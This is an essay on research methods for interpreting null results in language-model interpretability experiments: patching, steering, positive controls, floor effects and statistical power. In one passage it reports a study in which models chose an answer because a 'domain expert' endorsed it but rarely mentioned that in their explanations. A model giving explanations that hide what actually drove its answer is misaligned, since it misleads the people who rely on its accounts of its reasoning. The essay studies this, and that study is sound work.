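Neuropsychologists have long argued about a similar pattern in patients with brain injuries. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber considered the finding that temporal lobe damage impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spares touch, the temporal lobes might serve vision in particular, or they might serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could no longer tell things apart by touch but still could by sight. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

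Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, gives an example from memory research. After surgery on his temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant model of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice recalled that his first response on hearing about KF was that this pattern was theoretically impossible. KF's case shifted support towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

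An effect in the mode and a null outside it form only a single dissociation, because prompts outside the mode may be less sensitive to every intervention. A double dissociation requires a second intervention that has a larger effect outside the mode than the first one does.

Shallice showed that the exact comparison matters, and his point also applies to patching. The numbers below are invented effects for two pairs of interventions.

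| Intervention | Effect in the mode | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: weak | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pair 1: strong | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pair 2: component patch | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pair 2: comparison patch | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In pair 1, the strong intervention has the larger effect in both contexts, but the weak one has more effect in the mode than outside it, while the strong one has more effect outside. This doesn't establish a double dissociation, because the two could act on the same pathway at different strengths if the output saturates early in the mode and responds slowly outside it. In pair 2, the intervention with the larger effect in the mode has the smaller effect outside it. A general loss of sensitivity outside the mode can't explain that, because it would shrink both effects without changing which is larger.

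The induction-head experiment on Llama2-70B comes close to pair 2. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing previous-token heads when the prompt contained examples, and less when it didn't. But the first comparison used accuracy and the second had to use other measures, so the reversal may partly reflect the change of measure.

Interpreting even a clean reversal requires assuming that a stronger push never has a smaller effect. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* similarly proves that two measures can't doubly dissociate if both only rise with a single common source. Steering often violates this assumption. Concept injection in Claude worked at moderate strengths and broke down at high ones, and after the conversation about chakras, steering towards "yes" made "no" more likely. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* discusses an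 objection by Dunn and Kirsner that covers such reversals. They point out that an ordinary association can look like a double dissociation if nobody knows which way a measure runs. Researchers who steer models should therefore report the sign of each effect and try several strengths.

Critics have also questioned what a double dissociation can show about a system's structure. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes damaging the parts of a simple electrical system one after another, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that they can arise in distributed networks with no separable components. Davies accepts that other explanations are always possible and treats the argument from double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation.

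These criticisms are less serious for a claim about a gate, because that claim requires only that the component's effect depend on the mode, not that the model have separate modules. The criticisms do matter if the researcher also says which components form the pathway.

### The rule that a null establishes nothing

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) defends a stricter rule. A positive result must first beat a suitable control, and even then it doesn't prove the claim. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established".

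The experiments behind this rule tested whether a language model uses whatever caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. In the three main models, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

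Eftekharizadeh then took activations from the run in which the model answered and patched them into the run in which it explained. This moved the explanation run's output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a prompt where the expert had endorsed a different wrong option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was independent of which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh still did not conclude that the explanation ignores the expert, because the information might lie along another direction, in a nonlinear form, or in unpatched components.

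Eftekharizadeh was right not to interpret one contrast in the same study as a gate, because the search behind it may have been unable to find a pathway. In earlier work with a different hint, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer. The search found no such concentrated group for the explanation, which could mean that the pathway is open while the model answers and closed while it explains. But the search on the explanation run also failed a check on its power, scoring 0.57 and 1.85 on two criteria that each required 2.

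### Where the two positions disagree

Eftekharizadeh's rule determines whether a researcher may assert a claim, while the argument for confirmation is about how far a result should shift the odds. Much of the apparent conflict between them comes from this difference. A null result can make a gated pathway much more probable than an ungated one without establishing that the gate exists.

It also helps to separate two claims about the outside of the mode:

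- This patch has a much smaller effect outside the mode than in it.
- The pathway carries nothing to the output outside the mode.

The first claim is about a difference, so a large difference is a positive result. The strict rule allows it once it has beaten a control, such as a random direction of the same size, which should not show the same difference. The positions disagree on the second claim, which is about an absence. According to the argument for confirmation, a good enough null can make the absence probable, but under the strict rule, a null never supports a conclusion stronger than "not established".

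The strict rule seems right about the second claim in its most general form, since one patch can't test every way a pathway could act. But a researcher rarely needs a claim that general. The study's protocol treats a control direction as having practically no effect if the 95% interval lies within 0.1 of zero, where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice. A researcher could set a similar limit for the patch outside the mode and report that any effect is smaller than that.

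### Four hypotheses with invented numbers

The dispute is easier to judge with probabilities. All the numbers in this example are invented. There are four hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 0.25:

- G: the pathway is gated and works only in the mode.
- U: the pathway is ungated and works everywhere.
- N: the component is irrelevant.
- F: the pathway is ungated, but the measurement outside the mode is at its floor.

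The researcher finds an effect in the mode and a null outside it. To update, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of each result under that hypothesis, then divide by the total so that the four probabilities add up to 1. For G, the product is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.18. The total for all four is about 0.402, so G's probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.45.

| Hypothesis | Chance of an effect in the mode | Chance of a null outside | Probability after both |
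|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| U | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| N | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The null supports G over U, as expected from the argument for confirmation, and G is now nine times as probable as U. But F is slightly more probable than G, because the null is even more likely if the measurement can't move than if there is a gate.

The researcher then runs a positive control outside the mode, an intervention that should change the same output by another route. The control succeeds, which had a probability of 0.9 under G, U and N but only 0.05 under F.

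| Hypothesis | Probability before the control | Chance that the control succeeds | Probability after it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| U | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| N | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the control had failed, G would have fallen to 0.09 and F would have risen to 0.89. So the same null can be good evidence for the gate or almost none, depending on the result of the control, which doesn't intervene on the component.

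The result depends on the quality of the control. If the control is so strong that it would have a 0.6 chance of success even under F, then after it succeeds the probability of G is only 0.53 and that of F is 0.37.

The calculation also assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete, and Eftekharizadeh's caution matters most here. Suppose we add a fifth hypothesis, that the pathway is active outside the mode but a backup component hides the effect of patching it. If each result is as likely under this hypothesis as under G, more evidence of this kind can't distinguish them. With five equal starting probabilities, G and the backup hypothesis each end at 0.45. Removing the suspected backup along with the component could distinguish them, but another positive control could not.

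### Three conditions

First, the researcher has to show that the effect occurs in the mode. Without that result, the null outside and the successful control leave N at 0.47 and G at 0.45, so the more likely explanation is that the component is irrelevant. The effect must also be specific to the information the component is supposed to carry. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction for the expert's choice that had a clear effect. A random direction with similar statistics did not reproduce the effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

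The researcher must also compare the two effects directly. Suppose the effect is 0.50 in the mode and 0.30 outside, each with a standard error of 0.20. The first is statistically significant by the usual standard and the second isn't, but the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.28 and could easily be chance. Jernigan, Gamst and colleagues (2003), in *More “mapping” in brain mapping*, found that the usual way of presenting brain-imaging results encouraged people to mistake this pattern for a real difference. Of 21 articles with suitable maps in one journal in 2001, 19 marked only the places where activity passed a threshold. Readers could not tell whether the unmarked places differed from the marked ones or had narrowly missed the threshold. Jernigan and colleagues require a significant interaction before such a pattern is called a dissociation, and the same standard suits a claim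 that an effect differs between the mode and outside it.

Second, the researcher has to predict the null before running the test. The factor of nine between G and U applies to one prompt context that the researcher named beforehand. Suppose the researcher instead tries ten contexts and reports any that gives a null as outside a mode. If each context has a 10% chance of a null under U, and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one null. Even if at least one null is certain under G, that result is only about 1.5 times as probable under G as under U.

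Third, the test outside the mode must be able to detect an effect of the size the ungated pathway would produce. Showing that the output can change is not enough. In the explanation experiments, a deliberately large edit changed the model's text, but the edits under test left it unchanged in the great majority of cases. Eftekharizadeh attributes these zero effects to the coarseness of the measure.

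### Calling a null the wrong mode

Researchers can also use a gate to explain away a failed patch. When a patch has no effect where they expected one, they can say that the prompt had put the model in the wrong mode. If they can always say this, no result can count against the pathway, so a null can't count as evidence for it either.

Searching for the right mode can produce a convincing pattern by chance. Suppose the component is irrelevant and each test has a 0.05 chance of a false effect. Across ten independent contexts, the chance of at least one false effect is about 40%. A researcher who finds one then has an effect in one context and nulls in most or all of the others, which is the pattern a gated pathway predicts.

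Eftekharizadeh makes a similar point about methods, that if researchers abandon each one as it fails, the eventual success of another is not evidence. One result in the study also failed to replicate. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction for the expert's choice had an effect of 0.0018 on the prompts reserved for settling design choices, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final test prompts, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

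Still, an intervention sometimes does fail because the model was in the wrong mode. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model seemed unable to detect an injected concept until the prompt included a document about introspection. A researcher who suspects something similar should treat it as a new hypothesis, state which prompts belong to the mode, and then test it on new prompts, since the null result that suggested the hypothesis can't also count as a test of it.

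*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows how to keep the two stages separate. The researchers trained small blocks of input vectors, each making a language model perform one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number or editing a record. Blocks that worked alone usually failed when two were used in the same prompt. The paper labels which rules the researchers logged before the runs and which they amended later. It also labels exploratory analyses and analyses they added after seeing the results.

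One logged prediction was that the earlier of two operations would disappear. In the record-editing task, however, the earlier edit was present in 60% to 72% of outputs and the later one in only 10% to 30%. The paper reports this as a failed prediction and does not explain it away by claiming that editing records puts the model in a different mode from shifting digits. It also does not infer a mechanism that depends on the type of task, because the two tasks differed in their models and training as well.

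### Defining the mode independently

To prevent the excuse, the researcher can define the mode by something other than the intervention's outcome. Eftekharizadeh applies this principle to the choice of layer, which must never depend on where the intervention worked. For a mode, the definition could come from the prompt's text, such as whether it contains examples, or from an activation recorded in the unpatched run, such as the strength of a suspected gate. Either way, another researcher should be able to sort new prompts into those inside and outside the mode without seeing any patching results.

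Defining the mode by the model's normal behaviour is more awkward. "Outside the mode" then means the prompts where the behaviour doesn't occur, so any ablation there will give a null because there is no behaviour to remove (a floor effect). To test the pathway on those prompts, a researcher needs an intervention that would add the behaviour if the pathway were open.

An independent definition can also be wrong. Eftekharizadeh chose layers by how accurately the expert's choice could be read from them, and admits that this favours early layers, whether or not the model uses the information there. Similarly, a chat template may be easy to identify but have little to do with the gate. Testing several kinds of prompt both inside and outside the proposed mode can reveal this mistake.

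In Gao and Gao's work on invented labels, the copying heads mostly attend to the labels only when one has already appeared twice. "A label repeats" is therefore a better definition of the mode than "the prompt contains examples", which would have led a researcher to expect the heads to matter in all of their prompts. The new definition does more than explain away null results, because anyone can check it by reading the prompt and it gives a new prediction that could fail. Among prompts with the same number of examples, patching those heads should have a large effect when a label repeats and little effect when none does.

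## Positive controls, floor effects and statistical power

In the probability example, a null result outside the mode was good evidence for a gate only after a positive control had succeeded there. That control should be part of a design with four measurements, in which the researcher runs prompts in the mode and outside it, with and without the intervention, and records the same output measure each time. The logit differences below are invented.

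| Prompts | No intervention | With the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the mode | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| Outside the mode | −3.0 | −2.9 | +0.1 |

The evidence for a gate is the interaction, 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. The runs without the patch show that the output starts so low outside the mode that a patch worth +2.0 would still leave it negative. Counting only answers would therefore show the patch flipping the answer in the mode and never outside it, whether or not there was a gate.

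The interaction, which is the difference between the patch's effect in the mode and its effect outside, is harder to measure than either effect alone. If both effects have the same standard error, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.4 times as large. Detecting the interaction takes twice as many prompts in each context as detecting the effect in the mode if the patch has no effect outside, and eight times as many if it keeps half its effect there.

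These four measurements don't show why the change outside the mode is small. The edit may have missed its target or been too weak, the output may already have been at its limit, or there may have been too few prompts to detect a change, and each possibility needs its own check.

### A positive control at the same site

A positive control should act at the same layer and tokens as the intervention under test, and the researcher should measure both effects in the same way. Otherwise the control can succeed even when no intervention at the tested site could change the output.

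Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, steered Gemma 3 4B along a direction that separates realised gains and losses from paper ones, a distinction that affects how people gamble. Across 648 prompts, steering hardly changed the model's wagers, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero at every steering strength. The average also rose when they reversed the direction.

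As a check, they steered the model while it classified each scenario as settled or open. The share it called settled rose from 14.0% to 19.8%, and fell to 12.0% when they reversed the direction. This is a weak control because the effect is small and they used a slightly different direction, different instructions and a different output. It suggests steering at that layer can slightly shift the labels, but not that any steering there could have changed a wager. A direction that separates the model's own high bets from its low ones would have been a better control.

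In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes a model's use of what it represents, the positive control is the direction along which the model's own answers vary.

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of output. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much of a given direction lies within a small subspace for moral content. At the last token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, directions that represent moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47. Random directions often scored as high, with a 95th percentile of 0.557, so a low score at this token can't show that another direction is unrelated to morality.

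This happens because activations at the last token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more at the request's tokens. With fewer dimensions, a random direction overlaps a three-dimensional subspace a good deal by chance. The same measurement worked at the request's tokens, so a positive control there would have passed even though the measurement failed at the last token.

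A control that is too strong proves little when it succeeds. Researchers can weaken it until its effect in the mode matches the component patch's, then run it outside the mode.

### When the positive control fails

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the positive control worked almost perfectly in some layers and almost never in another. The experiment tested labels for sparse-autoencoder features in two Pythia models. Each feature's label was the next token it was most associated with. To test a label, the researchers removed the feature's contribution and checked whether this worsened predictions of that token more than predictions elsewhere. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of similar features that had other labels.

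The remaining 55% are null results. Either those features lack the role their labels suggest, or the test missed it. As a positive control, the researchers instead removed the gradient of the labelled token's logit, which is the direction in which that logit rises fastest.

| Model and layer | Control detected | Control had the wrong effect | Features supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
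| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

"Wrong effect" means that removing the gradient direction damaged predictions of the labelled token less than predictions elsewhere. This happened in 93% of cases at layer 8 of the larger model. The same test supported 42% of the features in that layer but only 2% of the matched features, so it could detect effects there, and the fault was in the control.

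The control may have failed because a gradient describes the effect of adding a small amount of a direction, whereas the control removed whatever amount was already present. If that amount was negative, removing it would raise the token's logit instead of lowering it. Even a control that should work in theory therefore needs to be tested.

The paper relies only on the smaller model's two layers, where the test detected 90% of the controls. That figure probably overstates the detection rate for ordinary features, because the researchers used the same score to select layers with a valid control and to calculate the rate, and because a direction chosen for its influence on a logit is likely to have a larger effect than a typical feature. A second intervention, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 100 of the 222 features that removal had not supported. This intervention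 had no matched controls, but the result suggests that many of the null results depended on the choice of intervention.

Sometimes a failed positive control does show that a test cannot detect the effect it is meant to measure. In a separate experiment, the same researchers used a small language model to mark where a chain of reasoning changes its interpretation of a problem. Their positive control joined two complete solutions to the same problem, so it contained an obvious restart. The measure scored 0.39 at distinguishing joined solutions from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance, because the small model rarely marked any change. The researchers rightly drew no conclusion from their other comparisons, which scored 0.52 to 0.59.

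### Checking that the activation changed

An intervention can alter the output without doing what the researcher intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an example in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed one head's slice after the mixing, when every slice already contained contributions from all the heads.

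Huang compared this with zeroing the slice before the mixing. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads. A null result from the faulty code would therefore have provided almost no evidence about the head it was meant to test.

The faulty ablation still changed the logits, so a change in the output is not enough to show that an ablation works correctly. Huang's tests also confirm that the chosen head's slice of the activation is zero when it enters the mixing step, that the other slices are unchanged, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

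It also matters whether the edit changed the property it was meant to change. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026), an audio study, edited recordings to see how particular acoustic properties affect a model's predictions of listeners' arousal. One edit, which compressed the loudness envelope, did not change its target property as planned. The paper reports this as a failed manipulation, so the result is not evidence that the property has no effect.

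### Floors, ceilings and apparent specificity

A floor effect can make a component look specific to one task. Huang tested GPT-2 small on copying and addition. In the copying task, the prompt contains four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should supply the fourth. It was right 99.5% of the time. When it had to add two numbers from 1 to 20, it got none of 200 sums right.

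Ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero. When accuracy is near 100%, a large effect would show up, but ablating a head could make the right word much less probable without changing which word is most probable. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%, and both can rise or fall.

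Huang used half of the copying prompts to find the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. On arithmetic, the drop was about 0.27 nats, which is 0.139 less. If Huang had measured accuracy instead, the arithmetic score would have stayed at zero, and the five heads would have seemed to matter only for copying.

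### Random heads and random directions

The effect of 0.412 nats on copying was well outside the range for other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. The average effect was 0.029 nats for the first group and 0.051 nats for the second, and none of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen five heads.

The evidence that these heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic is much weaker. About 8% of random sets showed an advantage of at least 0.139 nats for copying (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to reporting the result of a larger run either way, and repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200. The advantage fell to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274.

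A real difference would usually become clearer with more data, so this counts against a specific role in copying, although it doesn't show that the heads matter equally for both tasks. The two scales may not be comparable, since losing 0.3 nats from a probability of 44% is a different kind of change from losing it at 0.06%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the advantage was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it, so someone who had tested only that model would have found specificity.

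For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same length, but a single random direction is not enough. Shih and colleagues found that a random direction as long as their function vector scored −0.316 in Llama, moving the model away from the right answer by almost a third of the full effect. *Represented but misread* compares each direction with 100 controls. Half are random directions chosen from those in which the activations vary most. The other half come from randomly splitting the texts within each class and subtracting one half's average activation from the other's, which shows what the method produces when there is no real difference to find.

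The way researchers draw the random directions can also hide a real effect. Reblitz-Richardson drew them to match the natural spread of activations, which is a sensible precaution in most models. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance, so nearly every random direction pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the random directions' scores was 0.92 out of 1, so hardly any real direction could have scored clearly higher. The main remedy was to rescale the dimensions to have equal variance.

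### Strength and resolution in Lagged Coupling

If steering has no effect at one strength, the push may have been too small. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested a range of strengths to address this possibility for a large set of null results. It covers six Pythia models at eight training checkpoints each. At every checkpoint, a simple classifier could read the answer to each task from the residual stream almost perfectly. Xun then steered each model along the classifier's direction and measured the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor.

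In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering had no more effect than random directions of the same length at the same place, and the effect stayed flat across all strengths tested. Five combinations passed the threshold, compared with about two expected by chance alone. Four of those five effects were in the wrong direction and occurred early in training.

Xun also reports a noise floor for each model, which is the typical size of a random direction's effect. It rises from 0.004 logits in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The largest effect of the classifier's direction in the study was 0.016 logits. An effect of that size would stand out in the smallest model, so the null results there are informative, but it would be indistinguishable from noise in the two largest models.

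These floors are averages, so they may hide differences between training stages. Two of the five significant effects occurred in the largest model, although no effect in the study reached half of that model's noise floor.

The flat curves and stated noise floor make these nulls more convincing than most, but the curves would also be flat if no edit of this size at this site could move the answer score. Xun describes no edit that did move it. Steering along the gradient of the score would be a natural positive control, because for small edits it has the largest effect of any direction of the same length. This control would be safer here than in the feature experiment, because steering adds a direction instead of removing one. If the gradient moved the score by a whole logit, an effect of 0.016 along the classifier's direction would be strikingly small, but if it moved the score by only 0.02,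 we could conclude little about the classifier's direction from the null.

The same edit also became weaker relative to the model's own activity. In the largest model, the natural component along the classifier's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. An edit of length 1 was therefore about 26 times as large as the natural component at the first stage and less than half as large at the last.

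The number of strengths limits what a statistical test of such a curve can show. Zhang and Yao first averaged 80 recordings at each of four strengths and calculated a rank correlation from the four averages. With four points, even a perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the test could not have reached significance. They then calculated a separate slope for each recording instead.

### The smallest effect a sample could detect

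A positive control tests the procedure, but a null can still come from too few prompts. The usual calculation multiplies the standard error by 2.8. If the true effect is that large, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it. (Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same 80% standard when they compared circuits.)

If the +0.1 in the first table has a standard error of 0.15, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as small as 0.42 outside the mode, far less than the 2.0 that an ungated pathway should produce. With a tenth as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.47 and the smallest detectable effect about 1.3. The experiment could then easily miss a pathway that kept half its effect outside the mode.

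To plan an experiment, the researcher can turn this into a number of prompts:

n = (2.8 × SD ÷ effect)²

If the standard deviation of the effect between prompts equals the mean effect, eight prompts are enough. If it is three times the mean effect, the experiment needs about 71. An experiment would often need more than a handful of prompts to detect effects as variable as those of inserting heads in GPT-2's name task.

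These calculations show which effects an experiment would probably have detected. An equivalence test instead uses the experiment's result to determine which effects to rule out. The researcher chooses a margin, δ, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that the test rejects this hypothesis exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

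In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35. If the researcher set the margin at 0.5, a quarter of the effect in the mode, the result passes the test. The researcher can then report that any effect outside the mode is less than a quarter of the effect inside it. With a tenth as many prompts, the interval would run from −0.68 to 0.88 and the result would fail.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises choosing and justifying the margin before seeing the data, because researchers could otherwise always pick one that their result passes. When nobody has set a margin in advance, reporting the smallest one that the data support is still useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results. One effect was −0.088 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.190 to 0.012. The effect isn't significant, but the data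 rule out an effect of 0.174 or more. That is enough for someone who cares only about effects above 0.2, but not for someone who cares about an effect of 0.1. The paper recommends calling another result, where the bound was 0.427, "inconclusive".

Very large samples create the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would have differed significantly from zero. An ordinary significance test would then lead us to reject a gate even if it blocked 99% of a pathway's effect. An equivalence test could show that the remaining 1% is negligible.

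None of this helps when a measure is at its floor. Accuracy on Huang's arithmetic task would be zero with or without an ablation, so the change would be zero and pass an equivalence test with any margin. To address this problem, *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a study of robot control, divides each effect by the largest effect the system could show, and treats the test as uninformative when that maximum is close to zero.

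A simpler check is to compare the smallest detectable effect with how far the measure could still move. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether prompting AI traders to be strategic reduced the error in market prices. In one group of markets, the median error was 0.69 and the experiment could detect a change of 0.36, so a null result was informative. In an easier group, the median error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38, so the experiment would probably have missed even a complete elimination of the error.

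### Working controls and too few trials

Zhang and Yao show how convincing an underpowered null result can look. In one part of their study, they tested whether people's brain activity predicted their own ratings of music. Electrodes recorded the brain activity of 31 people as they listened to short pieces and rated them on eight scales.

As a positive control, they tested whether they could tell from each listener's brain recordings how far into the session a piece was played. This should be possible because electrodes and alertness drift over time, and it worked for 29 of the 31 listeners. Of the 248 tests on the ratings, 9 reached the 5% significance level, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance.

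The researchers also made the measurement more sensitive by removing signals from eye movements. The number of listeners who passed the control rose from 26 to 29, while the number of apparent links with ratings fell from 13 to 9. This is a good argument that noise in the measurement was not hiding links with ratings.

But each listener had rated only about 30 pieces. Zhang and Yao simulated data with a known link between brain activity and ratings and analysed it the same way. With 30 trials, they detected a correlation of 0.40 only 10% to 13% of the time, compared with a false-positive rate of 5%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 314 trials per person, and a correlation of 0.20 would take 1,364. They conclude that the test is uninformative about correlations weaker than about 0.5, a range that includes any they could plausibly have expected.

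The controls passed because drift over a session is much easier to detect than a link with ratings. Another dataset, with 75 listeners, confirms that 30 trials can be too few to detect a real effect. The brain's response to a tone was obvious in the group average, but with 30 tones per person the researchers could detect it in only 53% of individuals. With 240 tones, they detected it in 96%.

In an experiment on a language model, ten prompts may be enough to detect the effect of a powerful control but too few to detect a pathway's effect if it is modest and varies between prompts. Researchers can usually run more prompts easily, though prompts that differ only in a name may not count as independent observations.

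### How to check a null in a paper

1. Find the effect in the mode. If the paper doesn't report one, the component may simply be irrelevant.
2. Look at the output outside the mode before the intervention. If it can't move much in the predicted direction, the null is uninformative, however narrow its confidence interval.
3. Look for a direct check that the intended activation changed. A change in the output is not enough.
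4. Look for a positive control outside the mode at the same layer and tokens, with the same measure. If there is none, or if it failed, treat the null as undecided.
5. Compare the control's effect with the effect the pathway should have. A much larger one says little about whether the test could detect the pathway.
6. Check that the researchers tried several strengths and, for steering, both directions.
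7. Multiply the width of the 95% confidence interval by 0.7 to get the smallest effect the experiment would probably have detected. If this is larger than the effect in the mode, the sample was too small.
8. Subtract the effect outside the mode from the effect inside, and check that the interval for the difference excludes zero. Random interventions of the same size should not show the same difference.
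9. Use the 90% interval outside the mode to say how large an effect could remain there.
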